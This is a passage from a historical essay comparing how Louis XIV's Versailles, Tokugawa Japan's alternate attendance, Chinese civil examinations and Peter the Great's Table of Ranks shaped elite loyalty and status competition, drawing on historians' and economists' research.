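| Military | 0.3 million (3%) | 1.5 million (8%) |
| Total | 8.4 million | 18.8 million |

Spending varied widely around these averages, with pensions alone ranging from 2.6 million in 1670 to 7.4 million in 1694. Still, the averages make it hard to treat Versailles as a case of control through cheap honours, because Louis was paying his nobles more than earlier governments had. He also spent heavily on display. In 1685 building took 15.3 million livres, about half of that year's court budget.

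Money can't be the whole explanation either. In the first half of the century, the crown spent 36% of a smaller court budget on pensions, yet nobles rebelled repeatedly.

The Habsburg court in Vienna cost far less than Louis XIV's, even as a share of the emperor's smaller budget. It also gave the ruler more control over rank. A new emperor could dismiss his predecessor's courtiers, no family could claim a high office as its own, and the emperor never sold these offices. Councillors and chamberlains ranked by the date the emperor had appointed or confirmed them. If insecure rank makes nobles quarrel with one another, they should have quarrelled more in Vienna than in France.

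Duindam found the reverse. French courtiers at every level fought constantly over precedence, while Viennese nobles were more deferential. The Viennese also kept a larger formal role in government, since senior courtiers often presided over councils. Property rights may explain some of the difference, because a French officeholder in a dispute was defending a family asset. Other differences complicate the comparison, however. The greatest French houses were much closer to their king in rank, and Viennese courtiers had another reason to obey the emperor, because they needed his help to rise into the higher nobility of the Holy Roman Empire. So at least one major ruler had an obedient court nobility without excluding it from power or setting its members against each other.

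### Nobles who never came to court

Versailles held only a small part of the French elite. Families content with land and regional influence had no need to go there, and Louis imposed nothing like the regular attendance in the capital that Japan's shoguns required of their lords. Something other than court life must have kept those families from rebelling.

William Beik's *Tax flows and society* (1985) traces where tax money from Languedoc, a large southern province, went, whereas historians had usually studied how much the king could extract. The money passed from peasants and artisans through financiers, who took a profit, and much of it then returned to influential people, often in the same province. Languedoc had revolted periodically under Cardinal Richelieu and his successor, Mazarin. According to Swann's summary of Beik's findings, Louis let the local elite keep control of tax collection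 and pocket large sums from it. He also gave out generous pensions and consulted provincial bodies about matters such as the cost of lodging troops, and the province settled down.

Roger Mettam similarly argued that the great nobles came to court to get the titles, offices and pensions that paid for their way of life, and that they continued to serve as generals, governors, ambassadors and bishops. Cardinals Richelieu and Mazarin had monopolised royal favour, and nobles who were shut out had rebelled because they saw no other way to get it. Louis distributed favours himself, and fairly evenly. On this reading, the nobles kept the peace because they could expect a reasonable share, which is close to the opposite of the view that Louis ruled by keeping them insecure. The benefits also reached people far from Versailles. Mettam's *Power, Status and Precedence* (1988) describes governors and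 bishops as brokers who carried provincial requests for patronage to the ministers and the king.

By 2005 this view had become the orthodoxy, at least among historians writing in English, according to Beik's *The Absolutism of Louis XIV as Social Collaboration*, but it has serious critics. Rowlands, in *‘Absolute monarchy’, dynasticism and the standing army*, objects that Mettam can't explain how a monarchy that had barely changed came to have an army four times as large and much higher revenues. He also argues that Languedoc was not typical and that the people who profited there were a few small groups, not the whole propertied elite. Louis shared resources with some elites but coerced others, and John Hurt has drawn attention to the coercion. In 1673 Louis forced the parlements, the high law courts that had helped to start the Fronde, to register his laws before they could object to them.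 By the end of the reign, their judges held heavily taxed and mortgaged offices that brought in little money.

### Evidence on Elias's side

The best evidence that Louis XIV used rivalry on purpose is in his memoirs for his son. He explains that he resolved never to have a prime minister and to divide his confidence among several men, and that he would question each of them about details when they least expected it. He also observes that the jealousy of one minister often acts as a brake on the ambition of the others. But he was writing about ministers, whom he could dismiss, and applying the remark to dukes who owned their posts requires further argument.

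The memoirs also record his order that all requests for favours come directly to him. This suggests that he did set out to be the source of patronage, whatever he intended the *lever* to achieve.

Great nobles lost formal power when Louis excluded them from the royal council, which also supports Elias's argument, but the exclusion was partial and did not outlast the reign. Louis ended the right of princes of the blood, his relatives in the male line, to sit on the council. Saint-Simon says that he admitted only one great nobleman, the duc de Beauvilliers, but this overstates the exclusion. Duindam finds that nobles never entirely disappeared from the council, and even princes and cardinals returned after Louis died in 1715. *The State and Political Culture* lists well-known generals among the ministers of state who served Louis and his successor. Great nobles also regarded the working office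 of secretary of state as beneath them, and Mettam argues that the king constantly took their advice in private.

Saint-Simon's explanation of why Louis XIV chose ministers of lower birth fits poorly with the view that the court was a gilded cage that tamed the nobility. Saint-Simon says Louis preferred such men because he could return them to obscurity at any moment, whereas he could not take away the advantages a great noble had by birth. If so, the king kept great nobles out of his council because he knew their standing did not depend on him.

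There is also some evidence that Louis encouraged rivalry at court deliberately. Spangler stresses how thoroughly families captured the great offices, but he also writes that Louis kept up the rivalries between officers with overlapping duties. The Premier Equerry, once subordinate to the Grand Equerry, gained a separate stable at Versailles that looked just as grand, and the division of authority between the two officers stayed vague. A few weeks after the king's death, a council ruled on their quarrel and upheld the rights of both. Duindam doubts that rulers habitually wanted such conflicts, since court ordinances were persistently aimed at preventing them. The vague boundaries are weak evidence for either view, because a king might leave them vague if he enjoyed the quarrel or if he was afraid of offending two powerful families.

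### The five links at Versailles

Louis came fairly close to being the *one grantor* of new favours. Beik found that the dominant patronage network in Languedoc was, for the first time, a royal one. But much of the existing rank was outside Louis's control. Members of foreign ruling families who lived at court could attend the *lever* by right of birth. Leading courtiers also granted favours on a smaller scale. Spangler shows that the comte d'Armagnac, Grand Equerry for most of the reign, used his private time with the king to get offices and pensions for his clients. An ambitious provincial noble might therefore gain as much by courting Armagnac as by courting Louis.

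Rank at court was visible, but at the top it was fairly secure, because a family could keep its position even when one of its members was disgraced for bad manners. In 1684 the prince de Turenne, standing in for his father as Grand Chamberlain, forgot to take off his gloves when he handed the king his shirt, and the fringes hit Louis in the face. Turenne had offended before, and Louis sent him away from court. His relatives were alarmed, and his uncle, a cardinal, tried to make peace. Turenne never succeeded to the office, but his family kept it for another ninety years. Lesser courtiers who owned no office were less protected, and Elias's account may fit them better.

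Nobles did compete in costly ways, and French courtiers probably drew more of their income from the court than Viennese courtiers did. This shows they needed royal money, but much of it had become theirs by right. Around 1680, the Grand Master of the Household earned 3,600 livres in wages and another 56,800 in extras. To show that court life drained the nobility's wealth, a historian would have to compare what families spent at Versailles with what they gained there, and then compare the result with the finances of similar families who stayed at home. Famous bankruptcies are a poor substitute for that comparison. The most famous, that of the prince de Guéméné, who owed 33 million livres, came in 1782, long after any threat of a noble army had passed.

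It is harder to judge whether the competition *weakened ties among rivals*. Courtiers quarrelled over precedence, but they also formed shifting factions to get what they wanted, so they could still cooperate. Elites were also divided before Versailles, so the court there cannot have been the original cause of their disunity. According to Rowlands's summary, Sharon Kettering's research found that elites in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries were so divided that they struggled to stay united even against a common threat.

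The case is weakest on the *loss of independent standing*. The Condé family went on to have immense influence as governors of Burgundy, even though its head had led the princes' revolt, and Swann's own research there supports this. Absence did not necessarily weaken a governor, because people in the province needed someone at court who could speak to the king. The governors of Provence and Languedoc did become less important. But the Condé example still counts against the claim that life at court cut great nobles off from their provinces, since the family with the most alarming record should have been the first to lose its hold.

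### Why the peace does not identify its cause

The great nobles were quiet from the 1660s, two decades before the court settled at Versailles, and the *lever* took its classic form only after 1684, so the palace and its mature ceremonies cannot have been what first quieted them. Status competition may still have been a cause, because courtiers had already competed for favour at Louis's earlier residences.

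Too much else changed at about the same time to tell how much any one change contributed to the peace. An adult king replaced an unpopular cardinal and took over the distribution of favours. Provincial elites got a better bargain. The army grew to about 320,000 men in 1693, and Louis insisted on his right to appoint its officers, down to the most junior lieutenant. According to Rowlands, ideas about noble behaviour changed too. Condé's treason had made the rebellious hero look disgraceful, while conduct books and new academies taught young nobles that honour lay in self-control and service. Each of these changes could have reduced the risk of revolt. Beik adds in *Absolutism and class* that historians could treat Louis's success as a simple act of will only as long as they thought the Fronde was a frivolous detour.

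Languedoc calmed down although its governors were inactive and its local elite mostly stayed at home, which suggests that peace in a province did not require its leading families to compete at court. But shared tax money does not fully explain the calm either. Rowlands notes that Beik's study of Languedoc stops in 1685, before two long wars in which the crown pursued its own interests more forcefully. The great nobles did not rebel during those wars, even though the bargain had become worse for many of the elite.

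### What Louis's successors inherited

Duindam's objection that such manipulation needs "mastermind-kings" applies to individual reigns as well as to dynasties, since even a formidable ruler is vulnerable in youth and old age. Across Europe and Asia, he finds astute princes followed by figureheads at the mercy of the people around them. Loyal followers also tended to become entrenched elites, as the janissaries did. Many political thinkers of the time concluded that dynasties move in cycles, and Duindam suggests they had a point.

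Before Louis XIV, sixteenth-century French kings had promoted magnates from outside the royal family as a counterweight to the princes of the blood. The strategy worked so well that one of the promoted families, the Guises, became too powerful, as Spangler recounts. By the reign of Henri III, three Guises held three of the eight great offices of the crown, and the family was filling the court with its own clients. Henri tried to regain control by limiting the number of great offices, and in December 1588 he had the duc de Guise and his brother murdered.

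Louis XIV left his successors a calmer court but fewer offices they could freely grant. In 1717 the regent for the young Louis XV raised the brevet on the office of Grand Equerry to a million livres, so any king who wanted to choose someone else would have to find that sum. In 1780 Louis XVI had to fight to recover the money that the Grand Chamberlain was making from the sale of valets' posts. A king could please a powerful family at no immediate expense by promising that a son would inherit his father's office, but the next king then had to keep that family loyal without having the office to offer.

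## Compulsory attendance and costly display in Tokugawa Japan

The shoguns of Japan made their lords spend about half their adult lives in the capital, whereas Louis XIV let most French nobles stay at home. From 1603 to 1868, shoguns of the Tokugawa family ruled in the emperor's name from Edo, now Tokyo. Under them, more than 260 lords, called *daimyo*, each governed a domain with its own soldiers and taxes. *Sankin Kotai* (Amyx, 1997) reports that the shogun directly held only about a quarter of the land and that the lords together could have defeated him. *Bureaucracy and Army in Tokugawa Japan* describes the shogunate as lacking the administration and finances to rule the whole country itself.

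### Every other year in Edo

Under *alternate attendance*, or *sankin kōtai*, a lord usually spent one year in Edo and the next in his domain, while his wife and heir stayed in Edo as hostages. The shogunate made the system compulsory in 1635 for the "outer" lords, whose families were not long-standing Tokugawa allies, and in 1642 for the rest. Guards at highway checkpoints looked for guns being brought into Edo and for hostages trying to leave.

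The 1635 law mostly turned an existing custom into a duty. After the first Tokugawa shogun won the decisive battle of 1600, many lords came to pay their respects, built houses in Edo and offered hostages on their own initiative. The Shimazu family, who ruled Satsuma in the far south and had fought on the losing side, were among the first to offer relatives as hostages. The shoguns therefore built on a custom rather than inventing the system to ruin their rivals, though they may have seen that use for it later.

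Some lords had lighter duties. For much of the period, the lord of Tsushima, who handled relations with Korea, came to Edo only every third year, and the lord of Matsumae in the far north came every sixth, according to SamuraiWiki's *Sankin kotai*. About thirty others, including senior officials, lived mainly in Edo.

### What attendance cost

The domain of Tosa, on the island of Shikoku, moved roughly 1,500 to 3,000 people on each journey of about 500 miles. SamuraiWiki gives its budget for 1688 in *kan*, a weight of silver:

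| Tosa's spending in 1688 | Kan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journey | 300 | 8% |
| Edo mansion | 1,422 | 36% |
| Repayment of merchants' loans | 1,042 | 26% |
| Everything else | 1,189 | 30% |
| Total | 3,953 | 100% |

The journey and the mansion took 44% of the budget. Adding the loans brings the figure to 70%, though some of that debt may have had other causes. Across all domains, attendance typically took between 40% and 70% of spending.

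Tosa spent far more on living in Edo than on traveling there. In 1694, more than 4,550 of its people were in the city with their lord. From the early eighteenth century, between 250,000 and 300,000 people, around a quarter of Edo's population, lived in the domains' compounds there. Luke Roberts's *Mercantilism in a Japanese Domain* (1998) describes how Tosa's lord spent outside the domain most of the taxes he collected, on attendance and other duties to the shogun.

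### How the lords displayed their rank

A lord's rank determined where he sat in the shogun's palace and who went first when two lords met on the road. The shogun received high-ranking lords individually and the others in groups.

Rank also governed what a lord's men could carry in processions, as Vaporis (2005) describes in *Lordly Pageantry*. The senior branches of the Tokugawa family could have four spears carried around the lord's palanquin, Satsuma and Sendai could have three, and lesser lords had one or two. Only thirty-one families could display a *naginata*, a blade on a long pole, and only about thirty could bring a portable tea kit. Publishers sold guides with drawings of this equipment, so onlookers could identify a passing lord and his rank.

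Lords cared about these privileges. The small domain of Hachinohe put gold crests on its luggage without permission, and its men kept the crests covered until the procession left Edo. After the lord of Aizu served as the shogun's messenger to the emperor, his domain asked for a third spear, a lacquered palanquin and a tiger-skin saddle cover, and the shogunate agreed to all three. A year later Aizu asked to use gold crests, and the shogunate allowed them only outside Edo.

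The shogun was nearly the only grantor of regalia, and he could reward a lord at almost no expense. But many of these privileges were fairly secure because they belonged to families and lasted for generations. The lords of Morioka, for example, displayed tiger skins that the first shogun had given to an ancestor.

The size of a retinue brought a different kind of prestige, which depended on the judgment of other samurai and the crowds along the road rather than on the shogun. In 1843 a samurai named Maki Yasuomi wrote that Kumamoto's procession was probably the finest in Japan, that Chōshū's was half as large but very well disciplined, and that three others were not worth looking at.

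### Whether the shogunate wanted the spending

The shogunate warned lords to bring fewer people in 1635, 1653, 1701 and 1712, and in 1721 it limited the largest domains to about 450 men each. Kaga, the richest domain, was bringing about 3,000. Vaporis suggests that the limits may have covered only the main body of the procession or the men attached directly to the lord, but thinks Kaga far exceeded them even so.

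Rules from 1658 allowed Tosa's lord a retinue of about 1,800 people, but he brought 2,531 in 1688 and 2,813 in 1697. Some lords also hired townsmen to fill out the ranks when they entered or left Edo, and kept doing so after the shogunate banned it. In 1721 a senior Aizu official opposed cutting the domain's retinue, arguing that Aizu's reputation would suffer if people found out.

The shogunate had good reasons to object to large retinues, which crowded Edo, overburdened the highways, and brought potentially hostile soldiers into the capital.

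Tosa would have faced a huge bill for attendance even if its lord had obeyed the 1658 limit on the size of processions. The people he brought beyond that limit probably accounted for a minority of the spending. In 1688 there were about 730 of them. If travel costs rose in proportion to numbers, they cost about 87 kan, or 2% of the domain's budget. If the costs of the Edo mansion also rose proportionally, the total was nearly 500 kan, or 13%. This rough calculation leaves out other kinds of display, such as expensive clothes and buildings.

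Early shoguns seem to have been willing to strain the lords' finances. They demanded help with castles and public works so often that even the wealthiest lords struggled to pay.

By the late eighteenth century, however, the shogunate was willing to lighten Tosa's burden. In *The decline and restoration of domain finances*, a later chapter of his book, Roberts quotes Tosa's lord announcing spending cuts and a request to the shogun to live at a lower status. In 1787 the lord asked to serve as if his domain produced 100,000 *koku* of rice a year instead of 200,000 (a koku was roughly what one person ate in a year). The shogunate agreed for ten years, then extended the arrangement twice, until 1816. By 1854 Tosa had repaid 83% of its debt, according to SamuraiWiki.

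A shogunate that wanted to keep Tosa poor would have had little reason to agree, although it may have feared that a bankrupt lord could not serve at all. The request also shows that a lord could decide his rank was too expensive. Other lords cut their spending without asking for a lower rank. Kumamoto's procession shrank from 2,720 people in 1645 to 546 in 1777, and Vaporis thinks money troubles probably explain such cuts better than the shogunate's orders do.

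### Draining the lords or building trust

Until recently, most historians thought that the shogunate imposed alternate attendance and that its expense reduced the risk of rebellion. Clements (2022), in *Alternate Attendance Parades in the Japanese Domain of Satsuma*, traces this theory back at least to the Confucian scholar Ogyū Sorai. Sorai was born in 1666, a generation after the 1635 attendance law, so he could not have known at first hand why the shogunate passed it.

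Newer research emphasises what the lords gained. From the mid-eighteenth century, the shogunate could no longer enforce set times for attendance, and lords came when it suited them. Clements shows that the Shimazu also used the journey to strengthen their authority at home. Fifteen eyewitness accounts from 1677 to 1714 describe Shimazu visits to a village of Korean potters, whose ancestors the Shimazu armies had brought back as captives. The villagers danced and displayed their pottery, and the two sides exchanged gifts. The visits thus gave the lord a regular chance to show his subjects that he was their ruler, during a journey made to honour the shogun.

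Other evidence suggests attendance weakened lords at home. Over time, heirs began to grow up in Edo, so most lords barely knew their domains when they inherited them. Some made up for this with a grand first entry. Around 1826 a new lord of Kumamoto arrived with 3,000 men, while the predecessor who had adopted him had travelled with 694 in 1812. Vaporis thinks adopted lords had a particular need to display their authority.

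Amyx argues that alternate attendance also created trust among the lords. In the civil wars before 1600, lords had exchanged hostages with their neighbours, but each had only a few close relatives to offer. The shogunate gathered all the lords' hostages in Edo. Anyone who attacked the city would endanger the families of all the other lords, including possible allies, so each lord had a reason to stop the others from attacking. Lords who felt safer from their neighbours also had less reason to strike first.

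This argument depends on hostages rather than honours, and it is compatible with the older theory. Amyx accepts that attendance kept the lords financially weak, and also claims that disputes over rank divided them. The argument is less convincing about the shogun, who gave the lords no hostages in return. Amyx says a norm of benevolent rule restrained him. Amyx also treats the lack of any serious test of the system as a sign of its stability, but the record would look the same if the lords had merely been too poor or frightened to rebel.

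Attendance also helped create a shared culture. In *Tour of Duty*, Vaporis follows samurai who carried ideas, goods and techniques between Edo and the domains, and sometimes directly from one domain to another. These contacts may have strengthened ties that a contest for rank was supposed to weaken, although people with the same tastes can also compete more easily.

Hostages, checkpoints and the shogun's power to confiscate a domain would have discouraged rebellion even if every lord had travelled without costly display. Because nearly all lords faced both these controls and the competition for rank, we cannot tell from their obedience how much the competition contributed.

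### The relaxation of 1862 and the fall of the shogunate

In 1862, after leading lords called for reform, the shogunate reduced attendance to once every three years and let wives and heirs go home. By some estimates, as many as 360,000 people left Edo during the 1860s. According to Amyx, lords released from their duties began gathering in Kyoto and other cities and plotting against the shogunate. The shogunate tried to restore the old rules in 1864, but many lords made excuses. Shimazu Tadayoshi, the last lord of Satsuma, said he was ill or had hurt his feet and needed the hot springs near his home, and he never performed attendance. By 1868, a small coalition of domains, including Satsuma, had overthrown the shogunate.

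The sequence suggests that alternate attendance had helped to hold the regime together, but the shogunate was already in serious trouble. After the American naval commander Matthew Perry arrived with his fleet in 1853, the shogunate undermined its legitimacy by giving in to foreign demands. It also made the lords pay for coastal defence when many were already short of money. Some raised taxes, which provoked popular resistance. The lords now had a practical reason to stay at home, because many of their castles stood at important defensive points. The shogunate looked weaker still when it later sent an army against the rebellious domain of Chōshū and failed to defeat it.

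Foreign pressure and the fiscal crisis could therefore have caused both the relaxation and the collapse. A stronger shogunate might have kept the rules, or relaxed them without falling. Fewer visits alone are unlikely to explain the collapse, because the shogunate had already enforced attendance loosely for about a century, and Tsushima's lord had long followed the three-year cycle that other lords received in 1862.

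Even if the reform did bring down the shogunate, it changed several things at once. Lords had fewer occasions to compete over processions, but they also recovered their hostage families, saved money and spent more time away from the shogun's supervision. The return of the hostages is at least as plausible a cause as the decline in display. Two centuries of rivalry over spears and retinues had not left the domains too divided to form a coalition.

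### Laws against display

Many rulers restricted display instead of encouraging it. *Sumptuary laws* limited what people of each rank could wear or spend, for example by reserving certain silks for nobles. Where people obeyed them, these laws made existing ranks more secure, whereas managed status competition works by making rank insecure.

Desierto and Koyama (2024), in *The Political Economy of Status Competition*, explain why sumptuary laws became common and then disappeared. In their model, the elite care about the gap between their luxury spending and that of the people below them. They can widen it by buying more luxuries or by passing a law that bars others from buying them. The law costs money to enforce, and people who break it risk a fine.

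Suppose a merchant needs 8 coins for food and wants a silk coat that costs 5. If a law banned the coat, wearing it would cost another 4 in expected fines. With an income of 10, the merchant cannot afford the coat, so the elite don't need a law. With 15, the merchant can afford the coat but not the fines, so a law deters the purchase. With 20, the merchant can afford both and ignores the law, and the elite do better to spend on finer clothes than on inspectors. Sumptuary laws should therefore become more common as a society grows richer, then less common as it grows richer still. In the model, this pattern is stronger where the elite take a smaller share of income, because the people below them are closer to catching up.

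To test this, Desierto and Koyama collected 1,181 European laws from between 1100 and 1850 and compared their number with estimates of income per person. Laws were most frequent at middle incomes. At lower incomes, an extra $100 per person (in 1990 dollars) was associated with about 2 to 2.5 more laws per century, and the relationship reversed at higher incomes. But the main analysis had only 50 observations, and the estimates became imprecise when they compared each country only with itself over time. They warn against treating these results as proof of cause and effect.

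Desierto and Koyama had better evidence for the rise of sumptuary laws. Outbreaks of plague in Italian cities killed workers and pushed up survivors' wages. Using more than 300 laws from over 40 cities, they found that each outbreak in the previous two decades was associated with about a fifth more sumptuary laws. The result held when they left out the Black Death of 1347 to 1352, and it was stronger in cities where they expected the elite to take less. But plague may also have changed attitudes to luxury, and the Italian data end in 1500, before the laws declined. They also counted renewed laws as new ones and did not measure how strict each law was.

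Officials in the German community of Wildberg, which had about 1,300 inhabitants, enforced these laws by fining 110 people for forbidden clothing in one year, 1713–14.

Japan's sumptuary laws, like Europe's, increased as commerce grew. The shogunate passed more of them in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but unlike Europe's, they did not fade away as the country became richer. The new government abruptly abolished them after 1868. Some of the laws applied to the lords, including a rule that limited a daimyo's wedding to ten horses and twenty standard-bearers.

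## Examinations and rank ladders in China and Russia

A royal court mostly ranked people who were already powerful, whereas a *rank ladder* is open, at least in principle, to anyone who meets published requirements. In imperial China men climbed by passing written examinations, and in Russia, from 1722, by rising through fourteen numbered grades of state service. Candidates did not need the emperor's personal attention, but they had to spend years studying or serving, which left them less time to build followings of their own. Ladders also carry a risk that courts do not, because a ruler who abolishes one disappoints everyone who was hoping to climb it, whereas Louis XIV could disappoint one duke at a time.

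### The Chinese examinations

Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, which ruled from 1368 to 1911, men took examinations on the Confucian classics at three levels. The economists Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, describe what each degree gave its holder:

| Degree | Where men took the examination | Average age of holders | What the degree gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
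| Literatus (*xiucai*) | Prefecture capital | 24 | Freedom from taxes and corporal punishment, and access to paid work as teachers, secretaries and managers of local affairs |
| Recommended man (*juren*) | Provincial capital | 30 | Eligibility for lower office |
| Presented scholar (*jinshi*) | National capital, with a final ranking in the palace | 35 | A good chance of high office |

The government fixed the number of passes. For the lowest degree, each county had a quota, most often 8, 12, 15 or 20. Each prefecture, a unit of ten to twenty counties, had some extra places. About two million men registered each time for about 30,000 places, so roughly 1.5% passed. The examination took place twice every three years, and candidates could try as often as they liked at any age. If everyone had the same chance each time, a man who tried ten times over about fifteen years would have a 14% chance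 of passing.

Far fewer men reached the top of the ladder. Only about 27,000 became presented scholars during the Qing dynasty, but they filled more than 90% of its 4,200 most senior posts.

Clerks recopied the essays so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in one province for selling degrees. Preparation was still expensive. By one estimate, a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to support a single candidate, and 30% to 40% of households had that much, though the figures come from one region. Clans sometimes pooled money for a promising boy from a poor branch.

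A son could not inherit his father's degree, and emperors wanted graduates to feel that they owed their success to the throne. In the tenth century the first Song emperor forbade new graduates to call themselves their examiner's pupils, and he added a final palace examination that he supervised himself.

### Whether the examinations tamed the great families

The political economist Yasheng Huang thinks the examinations explain much of the strength of Chinese autocracy. In *The Exam that Broke Society*, Huang (2023) argues that they merged every route to advancement into one that the state controlled, and left the rest of society short of educated people. On this view, no church, city or profession could become a rival source of status. In *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, Huang and Yang connect the examinations with the emperors' long hold on power. Because the examinations let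 far more men qualify for office, an emperor could replace any one official more easily.

The political scientist Yuhua Wang puts more weight on the ties between families. In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, he describes the elite of the Tang dynasty (618–907) as a "star network", in which leading families had close ties to one another and to local elites. Together they could restrain an emperor, and they shared an interest in a strong state. He describes the elite from the Song dynasty (960–1279) onward as a "bowtie", in which the leading families were split into factions, each with its own local base. Emperors could then play the factions off against each other.

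Wang believes that emperors who kept the elite fragmented to survive left the state too weak to cope with rebellion and foreign attack. According to VoxChina's summary of the book, local families whose sons passed the examinations used their influence to lobby for autonomy and resist central taxes. If Wang is right, graduates kept some independent standing. Some families sent sons into the official ranks to protect their position at home.

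The examinations probably did not bring down the old aristocracy by themselves, and the emperors who created them may not have intended them to. The Tang opened them to most men in 622, when the new dynasty was short of officials, and no surviving record mentions aristocrats objecting. Noble descent seems to have lost much of its career value before passing the examinations became much of an advantage. Then, in the 880s, rebels under Huang Chao devastated the capitals, where most of the great families lived.

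Later emperors saw the political use of the system. In 789 one demoted an examiner for passing too many sons of high officials. In 985 another struck relatives of three senior officials off the pass list, explaining that people would suspect favouritism even if the men had passed on merit.

Estimates of how much advantage families still passed on depend partly on who counts as family. Bai and Jia cite research in which 40% to 60% of successful candidates had neither a father nor a grandfather with a degree. Critics object that such counts leave out uncles, in-laws and earlier generations, and that including them makes the system look less open. A study of household registers in the north-east found that distant relatives improved a man's chances but did not shut other people out. The share of chief ministers whose fathers had held office fell from more than 60% in the seventh century to under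 20% in the Qing, although the records of fathers are incomplete.

Open entry might also protect a ruler without setting the elite against each other. *A Theory of Power Structure and Institutional Compatibility* (Jia, Roland and Xie, 2021) seeks to explain why ordinary people stood closer to the elite in rights and opportunities in China than in Europe, even though Chinese emperors had more absolute power than European kings. In the model, the ruler can take away what people have if they join a revolt that fails. People who own land and might gain office have more to lose, so they side with the ruler. A revolt without popular support is likely to fail, so the elite stay loyal too. A ruler who can punish more severely therefore gains more by raising ordinary people towards the elite's level.

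Jia and colleagues report that autocratic rule was more stable in China than in Europe between the ninth and fourteenth centuries. China and Europe differed in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but the model gives a reason for stability that does not depend on whether officials trusted one another.

### What happened when the Qing removed the ladder

On 2 September 1905, the Qing government abolished the examinations at every level, having earlier planned to phase them out over about a decade. Reformers blamed the examinations for China's weakness because candidates studied the classics instead of science or engineering. Japan's victory over Russia that year had strengthened the case for modern schools. A revolution that began six years later ended the dynasty.

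Bai and Jia (2016) used the examination quotas to test whether losing the examinations drove people to revolution. The government had set the quotas in 1724 and revised them only once, around the time of the Taiping Rebellion, so they did not keep up with population. Two prefectures of the same size could have quite different numbers of places. If the loss did drive people to revolution, revolutionary activity should have increased most in prefectures with the most places per head, because people there had lost the most.

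In the 2015 version of the paper, Bai and Jia calculated the number of places per million people in each of 262 prefectures. The average was 136. They also traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined the main revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. They compared how prefectures within the same province changed after the abolition, so that anything affecting a whole province in a given year would not distort the comparison. They also accounted for population, area, rivers, coasts, foreign trade and city size.

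In an average year, 16% of prefectures produced at least one new revolutionary. After the abolition, having about twice as many places per head raised that probability by 7.7 percentage points, nearly half the average. It also added about 0.38 revolutionaries a year, against an average of 0.7. This difference was not already developing between 1900 and 1904. In the 1911 revolution, prefectures with twice as many places per head were about five points more likely to have an early uprising, against an average of about 15%. The 1911 result is weaker evidence because it compares different prefectures at one moment rather than tracking changes within each one.

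Their explanation is that the abolition took away hope. Suppose life in the elite is worth 100 more than life outside it, and a commoner has an 8% chance of getting there through the examinations and a 10% chance after a successful revolution. Revolution then raises his expected gain by only 2. If the abolition cuts his 8% chance to 2%, revolution raises it by 8, which may be enough for him to take a risk he would have refused before. For the same reason, a governor with less at stake in staying loyal joins a revolt at worse odds. Where quotas had been small, people's chances were already poor, so the abolition changed less.

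In the full model, joining also becomes more attractive when others join and when people can organise easily. The data fit this too, since the quotas had a smaller effect in prefectures divided among several dialects.

### Other explanations for the revolutionaries

To check whether prefectures with many places were simply more rebellious, Bai and Jia looked at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, whose followers, mostly landless peasants, attacked foreigners and Christians. The quotas did not predict where the Boxers were active.

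They also looked for differences in quotas that had nothing to do with politics. Counties tended to form around small rivers, and each county usually received a quota, so prefectures with many small rivers tended to have more places. Prefectures whose candidates happened to improve just before the government introduced quotas in the fifteenth century also tended to receive more places for centuries afterwards. When they used only these differences, the estimated effect was about twice as large.

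The evidence gives little support to two other explanations for the rise in revolutionaries. One is that the abolition showed the dynasty was losing its grip, but tax revenues did not change in step with the quotas, and accounting for a prefecture's political and economic importance barely altered the result. The other is that existing degree-holders were angry, but the numbers of presented scholars and senior officials from a prefecture did not explain the rise. Many of these families could adapt by sending their sons abroad to study.

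Modern education contributed to the revolution, but prefectures that sent more students to Japan produced more revolutionaries both before and after 1905, so it cannot explain the sudden change. The remaining explanation is that men who had hoped to enter the elite lost their route into it. In 1904 the quotas predicted which prefectures supplied newcomers to the top ranks. By 1907, when the government favoured people with foreign degrees, they no longer did so reliably.

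The timing is still a problem because the largest revolutionary group, the Revolutionary Alliance, was founded in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition. The quotas predicted who joined it after the abolition on 2 September and not before, but its earliest recorded members had joined in July, so the earlier period is very short for a comparison. Some of the increase may have come from the new organisation's skill at recruiting educated young men rather than from the abolition.

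In *Social Mobility and Revolution*, Bai and Jia (2014) acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of losing a chance to rise from those of a fall in the value of an education people had already paid for. They quote the revolutionary leader Hu Hanmin, who asked who would have joined the revolution if the examinations had survived. Hu had passed the provincial examination in 1900, so he was not a commoner who had been shut out at the first step.

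Abolishing the examinations also changed how some existing elites behaved. Local elites collected surcharges to pay for public works, and those who hoped for a higher degree had a reason not to abuse the job. *The Making of Bad Gentry* finds that after the abolition, protests against local elites increased more in prefectures where prospects of promotion had been better.

This is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a ruler removes a ladder. It supports the idea that hope of advancement kept people loyal, but not the idea that competition kept them divided, because the results would look the same if the candidates had trusted one another completely.

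### Failed candidates who led rebellions

Even a working ladder disappoints most of the people who try to climb it. Hong Xiuquan, a village teacher from southern China, failed the lowest examination four times between the late 1820s and 1843. After the third failure he fell ill and had visions. He later read a Christian tract and concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus. The Taiping Rebellion, which he led from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people by most estimates. Traditional histories describe Huang Chao, whose rebels ruined the Tang capitals, as another failed candidate.

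Failure alone cannot explain why these men rebelled, because millions of others failed the examinations and did not. Hong belonged to the Hakka, a minority in conflict with its neighbours, and many of his followers were farmers, miners and charcoal burners who had never been candidates. Years of study gave him the ability to write, preach and organise. Courtiers who bankrupted themselves buying silk gained no such skills, so competing through study may use up people's youth and still leave them more dangerous. Hong did not object to examinations as such, and his government held examinations on its own religious texts.

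The dynasty used the ladder to defend itself. It gave larger quotas to places that contributed to the war, and it relied on degree-holders to raise troops. The most important of them, the presented scholar Zeng Guofan, built an army in his home province of Hunan that eventually took the rebel capital. Zeng stayed loyal to the emperor, but he had recruited his officers through personal and local ties, and their first loyalty was to him.

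### Peter the Great's Table of Ranks

Russian nobles had long ranked themselves by their ancestors' careers. Until 1682, a noble could refuse to serve under a man whose family had held lower posts than his own. Peter the Great, who expected nobles to serve the state for life, wanted a person's own service to decide his rank. His Table of Ranks of 1722 arranged posts in the armed forces, the civil administration and the court into fourteen grades. A commoner became a hereditary noble on reaching the lowest officer grade in the army or the eighth grade in the civil administration.

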